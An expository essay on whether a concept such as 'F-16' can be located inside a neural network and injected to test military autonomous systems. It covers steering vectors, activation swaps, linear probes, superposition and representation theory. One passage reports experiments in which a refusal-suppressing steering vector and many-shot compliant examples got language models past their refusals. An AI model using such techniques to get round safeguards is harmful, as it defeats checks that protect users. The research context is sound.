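# Can a concept inside a neural network be located and injected for testing?

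## The proposed test and how a network stores what it sees

Concept injection means changing the numbers inside a neural network partway through a computation, so that the network carries on as if some concept were present in its input when it is not. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights adjusted by training on examples, rather than from rules written by hand. Most people who inject concepts do so to study how networks work, but the technique could have a more practical use in testing. An engineer could give a network the intermediate conclusion "this is an F-16", with no F-16 near its sensors, and observe which action it outputs. In 2020, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US nonprofit that operates three federally funded research centres, judged that nobody could do this reliably in a trained network that runs as one undivided block.

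Such a test is needed because a common kind of failure can have different causes that look the same from outside. Suppose an autonomous fighter meets an allied F-16 and manoeuvres to attack it. The system may have mistaken the F-16 for a hostile type of aircraft, which is a fault in perception, or it may have identified the F-16 correctly and drawn a bad conclusion, which is a fault in reasoning. A perception fault calls for better training images, while a reasoning fault calls for a change to the decision logic.

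Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) made this distinction central to testing in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*. They describe an autonomous system as one that perceives, reasons and selects a course of action. They point out that when it responds wrongly, testers do not know beforehand which of these steps failed, or whether the sensor did. There are far too many combinations of input, memory, mission and possible action to test them all, and nobody knows the distribution to sample from, so testers have to examine the system's internal workings.

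Sparrow and colleagues use the example of the crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. They wrote before the official investigation had finished and offered the possible causes only as illustrations. The car may have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged where the pedestrian was in relation to the road. Either would be a perception fault. It may have predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way in time, which would be a reasoning fault. Or it may have identified the hazard correctly but left the braking to the human driver, because the designers knew that the car raised too many false alarms. To tell which happened, they argue, investigators need to know the state of the car's world-model before, during and after the crash. They use "world-model" to mean the database that perception,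 reasoning and selection all draw on.

An engineer would want to write to that database as well as read it. They could then enter "pedestrian, in lane, 30 metres ahead", run the remaining steps, and see whether the car brakes.

### The same test in ordinary software

In a hand-written program this is routine. The relevant part of the fighter's software might come down to two lines:

```
aircraft_type = identify(image)
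action = choose_action(aircraft_type, range, heading)
```

To test the second line alone, the engineer deletes the first and writes `aircraft_type = "F-16"` in its place. If the program still attacks, `choose_action` is at fault. If it holds fire, `choose_action` works at least in this situation, and the engineer next suspects `identify`. The engineer can test every aircraft type on the list in an afternoon without flying any aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats hand-written AI of this kind as "just software" for testing purposes, so standard methods apply.

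This works because the variable has a known place and a readable value, and because everything downstream gets the aircraft type from that one place. None of these conditions is guaranteed in a trained network.

### Layers, activations and two ways to inject

A neural network computes in layers. An image enters as a long list of numbers, and each layer turns the list it receives into a new one. In the simplest case it multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results up, and applies a simple function such as replacing every negative number with zero:

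*h*ₙ = *f*(*W*ₙ*h*ₙ₋₁ + *b*ₙ)

Here *h*ₙ₋₁ is the list coming in, *W*ₙ and *b*ₙ are the weights of layer *n*, *f* is the simple function, and *h*ₙ is the list going out, called the layer's activation for this input. Each position in that list is a unit. An activation is a vector, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The weights are fixed by training, while the activations change with each input. The last layer's numbers serve as scores for the possible outputs, such as "attack", "evade" and "ignore".

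Networks mostly use distributed representation, in which each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. Injecting the concept of an F-16 would be easy with a local representation, in which one unit stands for F-16s and nothing else, because an engineer could turn that unit up much as a programmer sets a variable. A toy layer with four units and invented numbers shows the difference.

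| Aircraft in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| F-35 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Airliner | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

No single unit here represents "F-16". Unit 1 is high for both fighters, and unit 3 has the same value for the F-16 and the airliner. An engineer would learn little from watching any one unit, and setting unit 1 to 0.8 while leaving the rest alone would not produce the pattern for an F-16. Using patterns lets the network represent more things with the same units. Four on-off units can represent only four things if each thing has its own unit, but they can form sixteen patterns. Similar objects can also share parts of a pattern, and through superposition a layer can store more concepts than it has dimensions.

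A distributed pattern such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) is as definite as any single number, but it is hard for the engineer to learn which pattern to use, and harder in a real network than the table suggests. An F-16 seen from below in haze produces a different activation from one seen side-on in sunlight, so the concept corresponds to a cloud of points. The same numbers also carry information about distance, heading and background.

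Engineers have two basic ways to inject a concept once they have some idea of its pattern. One is steering, which adds a vector to the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

*h* is the original activation, *v* is the vector meant to represent the concept (its concept direction), *α* is the chosen strength, and *h*′ is the altered activation from which the network continues. In the toy layer, subtracting the F-35 pattern from the F-16 pattern gives *v* = (0.1, −0.1, 0.5, −0.6). If the camera shows an F-35 and the engineer adds *v* at strength 1, the result is exactly the F-16 pattern.

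The same toy example shows two ways steering can go wrong. At strength 3, the result is (1.0, −0.1, 1.6, −0.9). A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero could never produce those values, so this is an unnatural state, one that no ordinary input would cause, and the later layers were not trained on anything like it. Steering can also fail when the starting image is different. The vector *v* turned an F-35 into an F-16, but if the camera shows an airliner, adding *v* at strength 1 gives (0.2, 0.8, 1.1, −0.4), which matches none of the patterns in the example.

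The other way is a swap. The engineer runs the network on a real image of an F-16, records the activation *s* at some layer, then runs it on a different image and puts the recorded numbers in place of the ones that the layer has just computed. Replacing the whole layer guarantees a natural state at that layer, because a real input produced it. It also brings across everything else that the layer held about the F-16 image: the distance, the sky, perhaps a second aircraft. To carry over less, the engineer can replace only some of the units, or only the part of the activation that lies along a concept direction. With *v* scaled to length one, that last version is

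*h*′ = *h* + (*v*·*s* − *v*·*h*)*v*

where *v*·*s* and *v*·*h* measure how far each activation extends along *v*. The altered activation then matches the F-16 run along that direction and the current run in every other. Such a mixture may again be a state that no ordinary input would cause.

Both methods require F-16 data at some point. A swap needs a recorded run, and the usual ways of finding *v* need examples. With injection, though, the aircraft would not have to be present at the test.

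### The testers' argument

Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case against all this in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a plan for testing military systems that make decisions. They start from the premise that testers can try only a tiny share of the situations a system will meet and must infer how it will behave in the rest. To infer this safely, testers need to know what drives the system's decisions. One of their examples is a self-driving car trained where the ground rises at the edge of the road, at a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the rise and pass every test, then drive off a cliff because the ground there doesn't rise. It processes its input the same way at the cliff as it did in the tests, but the testers were wrong about what it was responding to.

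According to Porter and colleagues, how hard it is to get the right idea depends on two properties of the design. The first is how symbolic it is. In symbolic processing, the intermediate contents have a meaning that people can read, like the variable `aircraft_type`. In sub-symbolic processing, such as the layers of a neural network, they do not. The second is how modular the design is. A modular system passes the output of one component to the next, whereas a monolithic system takes in all its inputs at one end and gives all its outputs at the other, without dividing the work between components. Porter and colleagues stress that both properties are matters of degree. A hybrid system might consist of several small neural networks that pass readable results to one another, with one turning pixels into edges, the next turning edges into corners, and so on up to objects. Testers could then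 check it module by module.

Deep neural networks tend to be sub-symbolic and monolithic. Porter and colleagues concede that fully symbolic systems are hard to optimise and typically perform worse on the specialised tasks for which people now build AI. The designs testers would prefer are therefore often not the ones that perform best. Sparrow and colleagues had already cautioned that their own scheme's division into perception, reasoning and selection may not be clean for some kinds of AI, or for humans in many circumstances. A monolithic network may have no single point at which perception has finished and reasoning has not yet begun.

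For systems of that kind, Porter and colleagues turn to what the Explainable AI programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called model induction. The method is applied to an existing network rather than used to train one. The tester uses "systematic testing to create a map of inputs" to outputs, for example by measuring how much each part of an image contributes to the final classification. In extensions of the method that cover the inner layers, testers label sub-features in the images, then look for statistical links between those labels and the activation of particular units or layers, to learn which features of the environment are relevant to that part of the network. In a footnote, Porter and colleagues judged this work to be at an early stage and extremely laborious, with mixed success. It also requires large amounts of realistic, labelled data that are also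 needed for training.

In another paper from the same institute, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) explain why the inner layers are such a problem. They put "instrumenting machine thinking" first in a list of ten recurring challenges. The internal state can be measured, but a complete description is generally too complex to understand, and too small a selection explains nothing. They see many tricky steps between a printout of the weights in layer 17 and the statement that a system recognises cats by their ears and colouring. Porter and colleagues add that in a neural network it is not even clear what to record between input and output, unless somebody has first put serious effort into model induction. They note that where a system does have readable intermediate results, the recording equipment can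 also run in reverse and inject values.

Porter and colleagues discuss aircraft under a different heading, the shortage of realistic test assets. The United States has no squadron of the Chinese stealth fighters they call J-30s, so American F-22s or F-35s play the enemy in tests. A human pilot can pretend that an F-35 is a J-30. But if an autonomous fighter takes no offensive action against the F-35s, the testers can't tell whether it has malfunctioned or correctly recognised them as friendly. In a hybrid system, the testers could relabel the F-35 as a J-30 as the information passes from perception to decision, just as they could relabel a shipping container as a tank. In a monolithic sub-symbolic system, Porter and colleagues write, the understanding of how a concept like "F-35" appears in the pattern of activation will be "fuzzy at best", even with model induction, and testers will find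 it "functionally impossible to reliably inject" the pattern partway through the computation.

They support that sentence with neither data nor a citation. It deserves some weight as the judgement of experienced testers about the methods of 2020, but it is not a finding. The job they had in mind is also harder than the diagnosis that Sparrow and colleagues describe. The injection would have to hold throughout a mock battle while the fighter's sensors kept reporting an F-35. An engineer who wants to know why one decision went wrong can replay a single recorded situation in a laboratory as often as necessary, so a method might be good enough for that work even if it were useless in a mock battle.

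Official guidance has stayed close to this position. In its 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense warns that the parameters of non-symbolic models have no natural interpretation, and describes four ways to diagnose these models. Three work from the input side: finding the parts of an input that matter most, fitting a simple model to the network's responses around one input, and changing an input in a way that should have a known effect. The fourth, monitoring during operation, can sometimes include internal behaviour, but only observes it. Sparrow contributed to both the 2018 argument and the guidebook, and presented the guidebook with Sara Jordan in a webinar, *Current Guidance for Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

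A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), goes a little further. It recommends instruments that trace a fault back to perception, reasoning or decision-making, and a test interface that lets testers manipulate a system's state as well as its inputs and outputs. Its examples of manipulation are adjusting sensor readings, injecting software faults and overriding control algorithms. They don't include putting a concept into a learned network. The department also cautions that for AI components, the instruments may not make the system understandable without additional explanation tools.

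### Four questions in one claim

The sentence about the F-35 runs several claims together, and evidence can support one of them and count against another.

**Can an engineer find the concept?** This is the "fuzzy at best" part. An engineer needs a vector, or some other description of a pattern, that is present when an F-16 is in view and absent otherwise, across angles, distances and weather. The pattern must not instead track something that tends to accompany F-16s, such as a desert runway. For the J-30, the network may have no pattern to find if the training data contained no examples of the aircraft.

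**Can the engineer insert it?** A pattern may correlate with F-16s even if later layers don't use it. Insertion succeeds if the network then does what it would have done with a real F-16 in the same situation. A fair test runs both cases and compares the results. If the engineer inserts the pattern at too early a layer, later layers may overwrite it with information from the camera. If the engineer inserts it too late, the network may already have computed its action.

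Porter and colleagues wrote that injection works "reliably", and the test depends heavily on that. In an invented example, 10% of injections fail and every failure leads to a wrong action, while faulty reasoning causes a wrong action in 5% of the runs where the injection works. In 1,000 runs the engineer would see 145 wrong actions, 100 of them caused by failed injections rather than by the network's reasoning. A 90% success rate would be impressive in a research paper, but here it would send the engineer after the wrong fault about two times in three. An independent check that each injection had taken effect would help a great deal, because the engineer could then discard the failed runs.

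Even a perfectly repeatable injection could put the network into an unnatural state, and its behaviour there may not predict its behaviour in flight. Even if every injected state were natural, an injected F-16 would probably be clearer than what the network perceives in real use, which is often uncertain or slightly wrong. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that testers who feed components only ideal inputs, without the noise and delay of real hardware, may overestimate what the whole system can do. A network might respond correctly to a clear F-16 every time and still attack one that it only partly recognises through cloud.

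## What theory says about finding and inserting a concept

Theorists have published several results that bear on injection since Porter and colleagues wrote. Most of the few that appear at first to rule out the F-16 test actually rule out something narrower, such as reading meaning off single units.

### Relabelling the units

Two networks can compute exactly the same function while their units mean quite different things. Suppose a layer has one unit for F-16s and another for runways. Take an invertible matrix *A*, meaning one whose effect a second matrix *A*⁻¹ can undo. Replace the activation *h* with *Ah*, and the next layer's weights *W* with *WA*⁻¹. The next layer then computes

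(*WA*⁻¹)(*Ah*) = *Wh*

exactly as before. Here is an invented case in which *A* has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8).

| In view | Original activation | Relabelled activation |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 in the air | (1, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| Empty runway | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| F-16 over a runway | (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) |

If the next layer doubles the F-16 unit's value and ignores the runway unit, its output is 2 when an F-16 is in view and 0 otherwise. In the relabelled network, weights of 2 and −1.5 on the two units give the same results. But the first unit's value is now 0.6 for an empty runway, so it is no longer an F-16 unit.

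Nonlinear units restrict this freedom a good deal. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which relabellings each kind of unit permits. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix is allowed. With ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, an engineer can only shuffle the units and multiply each by a positive number. An F-16 unit remains an F-16 unit after these changes, so single units may have a special status at such layers. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), a similar limit holds for GELU and sigmoid units, which are also common.

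Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether this matters for interpretation. They rotated the activations of image classifiers so that every new unit mixed many old ones, then counted how many units still matched a concept that people had labelled. In a standard network with ReLUs where the rotation was applied, the count fell as the rotation grew. It did not fall in a version without the ReLU, and it rose in a third network that also had no activation function there. The networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units to begin with.

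Transformers, the design behind language models and many recent vision systems, allow more kinds of relabelling. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. No unit-by-unit nonlinearity acts on that total, so a rotation can leave the network's function unchanged if every layer that shares the total uses the same one. Attention, the step that compares different positions in the input, can allow even more kinds of change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that in standard attention, one can multiply one set of weights by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in another set. Angles between vectors inside attention therefore depend on which of many equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach.

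A relabelled network still has concept directions. If adding *v* injects the concept in the original network, adding *Av* injects it in the relabelled one. In the table, adding (1, 0) to the relabelled empty runway gives (1.6, 0.8), which is the correct activation for an F-16 over a runway. The engineer also needs a direction that works in only one particular network, whose weights are fixed.

Retraining is a bigger problem. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. With a fitted linear translation between the halves, the hybrid was nearly as accurate as the originals. When the translation could only shuffle and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried. So an engineer cannot simply reuse old concept directions in a retrained network, but may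 be able to translate them.

### Reading a concept and writing it

The direction that detects a concept may differ from the one that inserts it. A linear probe with weight vector *w* measures the concept in an activation *h* as *w*·*h*. If the activations are relabelled so that *h* becomes *Ah*, then *w* becomes (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*, while an injection vector *v* becomes *Av*. Yao and colleagues stress that *w* and *v* are different kinds of object, which researchers often confuse because a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

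In the relabelled network above, the vector (1, −0.75) reads the F-16 perfectly. It gives 1 whenever an F-16 is present and 0 for an empty runway. The vector that writes an F-16 is (1, 0). Suppose the engineer adds the reading vector instead. In terms of the two concepts,

(1, −0.75) = 1.56 × (1, 0) − 0.94 × (0.6, 0.8)

so the network receives about one and a half F-16s and loses most of a runway. A perfect detector would have produced a bad injection.

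In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) construct a layer in which every concept can be read with small error, even though its reading and writing vectors are almost at right angles. To be read cleanly, a concept needs a reading vector that is nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' writing vectors. They also prove that if all the vectors have length close to one, each concept's reading and writing vectors must point in nearly the same direction. A trained network may not meet this condition.

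The partial swap described earlier used a single vector *v* for both jobs. A safer version keeps them apart:

*h*′ = *h* + (*w*·*s* − *w*·*h*)*v*, with *w*·*v* = 1

This formula uses *w* to measure the concept in both the recorded activation *s* and the current activation, then adds the difference along *v*. Unlike the earlier formula, it gives an equivalent result under any relabelling.

### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

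So far we have assumed that the network represents the F-16 as a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks represent high-level concepts this way. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the hypothesis precise for language models, which predict the next word of a text. They distinguished three senses of "linear" that people had confused: word pairs differ in the same direction, a linear probe can measure a concept, and adding a vector can change a concept.

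Let λ(*x*) be the model's final activation for the text *x*, and γ(*y*) the vector of output weights for the word *y*. The model gives *y* a probability proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). For two words that differ only in gender, the common normalising factor cancels:

log [P(king | *x*) / P(queen | *x*)] = λ(*x*)·(γ(king) − γ(queen))

Park and colleagues say that gender has a linear representation if the difference γ(*y*₁) − γ(*y*₀) points the same way for every pair of words that differ only in gender, such as "man" and "woman". That shared direction works as a probe because the log-odds are a projection onto it. Adding an injection vector must raise the odds of "king" over "queen" without changing the odds for any concept that can vary independently, such as whether the next word is English or French. The vector therefore has to be perpendicular to the probes for those other concepts.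 Park and colleagues construct the causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that converts the probe direction into the injection direction.

This result is of limited use to the engineer because it holds only at the very end of the network, where one linear step separates the activation from the output. A fighter's network may have only actions as outputs, such as "attack" and "evade". The same construction would then yield a direction for attacking rather than evading, so the engineer would be injecting the decision that the test is meant to observe. The concept "This is an F-16" has to be injected earlier, where nonlinear layers still follow and the formula is not guaranteed to work.

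It is also unclear which pair of examples would define an F-16. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that even truthfulness has no matching pairs of words. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the definitions to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". An aircraft type is closer to this kind of concept.

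Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Both papers from Park's group report that directions for unrelated concepts are perpendicular, as the theory requires. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern almost everywhere, including where it should not appear. Vectors in high dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, so the pattern is little evidence that a direction carries meaning. Adding the vector and checking what changes is a much more informative test.

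### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts are represented in more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that no rotation can split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles to compute sums such as "two days after Monday".

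A fixed steering vector works poorly when a concept's values lie on a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding the same vector to Friday, at (−0.90, −0.43), gives (−2.80, 0). That point lies midway between the directions of Thursday and Friday, at nearly three times the proper radius, so it matches no day and is an unnatural state.

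An engineer who knows about the circle can easily fix the problem by replacing both coordinates in its plane with Thursday's and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Engels and colleagues treat their circles as a revision of the linear hypothesis, not a refutation, because an activation is still a sum of parts, though some parts have two or more dimensions. In a network aboard a fighter, an aircraft's heading would be an obvious candidate for a circle, since 359 degrees is next to 0. Aircraft type has no similar reason to be circular, but this is a guess about networks nobody has examined.

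Curved representations that no small flat subspace contains would be harder to work with. Researchers have found some in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These "onion" representations appear to store a symbol's position in the sequence through the size of the activation rather than its direction. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored in non-linear form. An earlier candidate, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, became much less convincing when other researchers found a linear way to read the board from its activations. The lack of examples in language models is encouraging, but most current methods look for linear structure and would tend to miss anything else.

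### How much overlap a layer can stand

A layer with 4,096 units has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a capable network presumably distinguishes many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network might represent the extra concepts by training tiny networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active together, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when each was rarely active. The overlap caused interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active, and the networks needed a nonlinear step to filter it out.

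It is easy to estimate how bad the interference is if the directions are random. The dot product of two random unit vectors in *d* dimensions is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√*d*. For *d* = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the engineer reads concept *i* by projecting onto its own direction, the reading is

*zᵢ* + Σ *zⱼ*(*vᵢ*·*vⱼ*)

where *zᵢ* is the concept's true strength and the sum runs over the other active concepts. With 100 others active at strength 1, the overlaps partly cancel, and the noise comes to √100 × 0.016, or about 0.16. An F-16 that is present then reads about 1, give or take 0.16, and an absent one about 0. With the cut-off at 0.5, each kind of error occurs about 7 times in 10,000. With 1,000 active concepts the noise rises to 0.49 and the error rate to about 16%. A faint F-16 is also hard to see: at strength 0.2, it barely stands out from the noise of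 100 others.

The engineer can use the same sum to calculate how much an injection disturbs other concepts. Adding the F-16 direction at strength 1 shifts the reading of every unrelated concept by about 0.016, which is negligible. At strength 10 the shift is 0.16, as large as the ordinary noise, and at strength 30 it is 0.47, nearly enough by itself to switch unrelated concepts on or off. So distributed storage does not prevent injection in this model, but it limits how strong the injection can be.

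The directions in a trained network are not random, which matters most for the F-16 because similar aircraft probably share much of its pattern. If the F-16 and F-35 directions have an overlap of 0.6, an F-35 on its own produces an F-16 reading of 0.6 and passes the cut-off. The engineer can fix this with a reading vector perpendicular to the F-35's direction, as with the runway earlier, but has to know which look-alikes to cancel.

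Low noise in typical cases doesn't guarantee that a probe will always read correctly. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a layer needs so that linear probes work for *every* combination of up to *k* active concepts out of *m*. The answer grows roughly as *k*² log *m*. For a fixed *k*, a layer can therefore store a number of concepts exponential in its width, but the width it needs grows roughly with the square of the number active at once. With 100,000 concepts, 100 active at once and errors always below 0.5, the construction in their proof takes about 1.9 million dimensions. More efficient arrangements might need fewer. But a layer of 4,096 units that reads well on average may still fail on some combinations, which is a concern for testing.

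Superposition raises another form of the relabelling problem. If a layer has more directions than dimensions, many different sets of directions might describe it equally well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this does not happen under certain conditions. A set of directions must describe every activation exactly using at most *K* of them at a time, the inputs must produce a wide enough variety of combinations, and the directions must overlap little enough that their strengths can be recovered. Under these conditions, no other set can describe every activation exactly with fewer than *K* directions at a time. A set of the same size needs more than *K* for some inputs, and a smaller set needs at least 2*K*.

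If real networks meet those conditions, there is a definite set of directions to find, and Porter and colleagues were wrong to think of the pattern as inherently fuzzy. Peng and colleagues concede that the theorem does not prove such a set exists, and that its conclusion is so strong that it might count as evidence against the hypothesis. They tested its predictions with sparse autoencoders on two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. That is a lot of agreement, but it is not complete, and "F-16" may be a combination of several basic features rather than one of them.

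### Maps flexible enough to match anything

An engineer who cannot find a suitable direction might train a second network to locate the concept, without restricting it to lines or planes. The usual procedure starts from a candidate algorithm with a named intermediate variable, such as `aircraft_type`. The engineer trains an invertible map from the layer's activation to new coordinates, a few of which are meant to represent the variable. They then swap those coordinates between two runs, map back, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Even if it does so nearly every time, the network may not contain the variable.

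Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this conclusion does not follow if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under certain conditions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The possible inputs must be countable, which covers text and digital images, since pixels take a finite number of values. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables. These conditions are mild for a large network, although exact versions can fail.

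The proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies its input. An unrestricted map can use the activation as a key to a lookup table, compute the aircraft type itself, and then, when mapping back, select an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires. This is possible even if the network doesn't represent aircraft types anywhere. An engineer who used such a map to inject an F-16 would be testing behavior produced by the map and might mistake it for the fighter's own behavior.

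Sutter and colleagues showed that ordinary training can find maps like this. In one task, a language model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives something. Using a flexible map, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether pairs of inputs are equal, the match to a randomly initialised network was still above 80%.

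The result weakens one kind of evidence for injection but mostly doesn't affect simpler methods. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the match in the language model followed the model's real ability much more closely and was nearly perfect only after full training. Linear maps can still mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. The flexible maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the data used to fit them. An engineer can therefore make two easy checks. One is to run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, and the other is to hold back some aircraft images, backgrounds and situations until the map is final. If the injection works on the untrained copy or fails on the new scenes, the effect came from the map rather than from a concept in the network.

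### States that no input can produce

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) comes closest to a proof that injection is unnatural. It proves that, with probability one, no prompt could produce the activation that results from steering a language model.

Prompts are strings of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the states they lead to are isolated points in a continuous space. A shifted point matches a prompt's state only if it lands exactly on another of these points. Mishra and colleagues write the distance between the two as a function of the network's weights. With smooth units such as GELU, this function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing an example where the distance is not zero, so weights drawn at random give a match with probability zero.

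The theorem covers the usual way of making a steering vector, which is to subtract the average activation for one set of examples from the average for another. Someone could choose a vector to match a natural state at one word, but the steered and natural runs would then diverge at the next. The theorem assumes smooth units, random starting weights followed by a finite amount of training, and exact arithmetic. It therefore does not cover ReLUs or the rounding in real computers, although an experiment with a heavily rounded model gave similar results. Most importantly, the theorem concerns only exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could come very close.

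For the F-16 test, closeness matters much more. Adding a vector of length 0.000000001 would also produce a state that no prompt reaches, and the network would behave as it did before. If *g* stands for the remaining layers and δ for the added vector, then for ordinary networks over any bounded range

|*g*(*h* + δ) − *g*(*h*)| ≤ *L*|δ|

for some constant *L*. Small departures have small effects, although *L* can be large in a deep network and the formula does not say how large a step is safe. Networks also routinely handle activations they have never produced before, since every new photograph of an F-16 causes one. Whether later layers treat an injected state as they would a real F-16 is something engineers have to measure. A swap of the whole layer avoids the theorem altogether.

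Mishra and colleagues ran experiments that are more useful to an engineer than the theorem. They tested three small language models with two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. A search algorithm recovered the original prompt from every unsteered activation but failed at the first word on steered ones. When they instead took the nearest available word at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths.

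Measured by straight-line distance, a steered state therefore still looks like the original input with something added, even though the behaviour has changed. Likewise, an F-35 image with an F-16 direction added might stay closer to F-35 images than to any F-16 image, and the network might still act as if it saw an F-16. Distance alone would be a poor check on whether the injection had worked.

They also tried to produce the effect of the refusal vector with ordinary text, by placing up to 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations had moved further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour came from different internal states. This is a problem for testing because an injected F-16 and a real one could lead to the same action in one situation and different actions in another.

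It is doubtful how much of the theorem applies to camera images. Digital images are countable, so the counting step still works in principle. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10 to the power of 362,500 images. These are so densely packed that it makes more sense to treat pixel values as continuous, and then whether an image can produce a steered state depends on the width of the layer. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, ends with a layer of 2,048 units. Small changes to 150,528 pixel values can in principle move 2,048 numbers in every direction, so some image may well exactly produce a slightly steered state in that layer. ResNet-50's first layer produces 802,816 numbers, more than the image contains. The states that images can produce there form a thin surface in the space of all possible states, and adding almost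 any vector moves the state off that surface.

Even at the narrow layer, the image that produces the steered state might show an F-35 with faint, carefully arranged noise that no real camera would record. The engineer needs the injected state to resemble those that photographs of F-16s produce, and it may not, even if some image can produce it.

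## Studies that detect a concept with labelled examples

To make an injected state resemble the states that real F-16s cause, an engineer has to start from pictures of real F-16s. The usual procedure doesn't change the trained network. The engineer collects images with and without an F-16, runs them through the network, and records each image's activation at one layer. The engineer then looks for a vector that describes how the two labelled groups of activations differ.

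The simplest choice is the difference between the two clouds' means, which is also the usual steering vector. A linear probe, which takes slightly more work, adds a constant *b* to the reading *w*·*h* described earlier and classifies the image as showing an F-16 if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights *w* and *b* to minimize errors on the labelled images. The engineer then measures the probe's accuracy on images held back from training.

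*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to compare the layers of a network. The network's output classes became easier to separate at each deeper layer. The paper attributes this to the last layer, which is itself a linear classifier and so needs the earlier layers to separate the classes. A network trained to name aircraft should therefore represent the type in a form that a linear probe can read near the output. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a modern image classifier to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it identified the correct family for 92.2% of the test images.

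If a fighter's network outputs only actions, its training requires a layer to distinguish F-16s from F-35s only if the difference helps the network choose an action. Evidence about concepts that a network does not output is therefore more useful for the F-16 test than evidence about its outputs.

### What else differs between photographs of aircraft

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of images, which may not be the aircraft. This can easily happen with the best-known set of aircraft photographs, FGVC-Aircraft, because many of its variants are nearly identical. Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) released it in *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, with 100 photographs of each of 100 variants, from 70 families and 30 manufacturers. The Boeing 737-300 and 737-400, for example, differ mostly in length, which is hard to judge from a single photograph. Maji and colleagues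 suggest that counting the windows may be the best way to tell such variants apart.

Their baseline classifier, which used hand-designed image features, correctly identified 6.1% of the 737-300s, 90.9% of the F-16A/Bs, and an average of 48.7% across all variants. The F-16A/B figure probably means 30 out of 33 test images, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 76% and 97%. The dataset contains no F-35s, so the classifier wasn't tested on the comparison that matters most here.

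A probe trained to identify aircraft types from labelled pictures could score well by detecting sky, livery or viewing angle, because these can correlate with the type. An airline flies only some variants, so its livery is a clue to the variant. Fighters may appear mostly from below, banking against a clear sky, and airliners mostly from the side on a taxiway.

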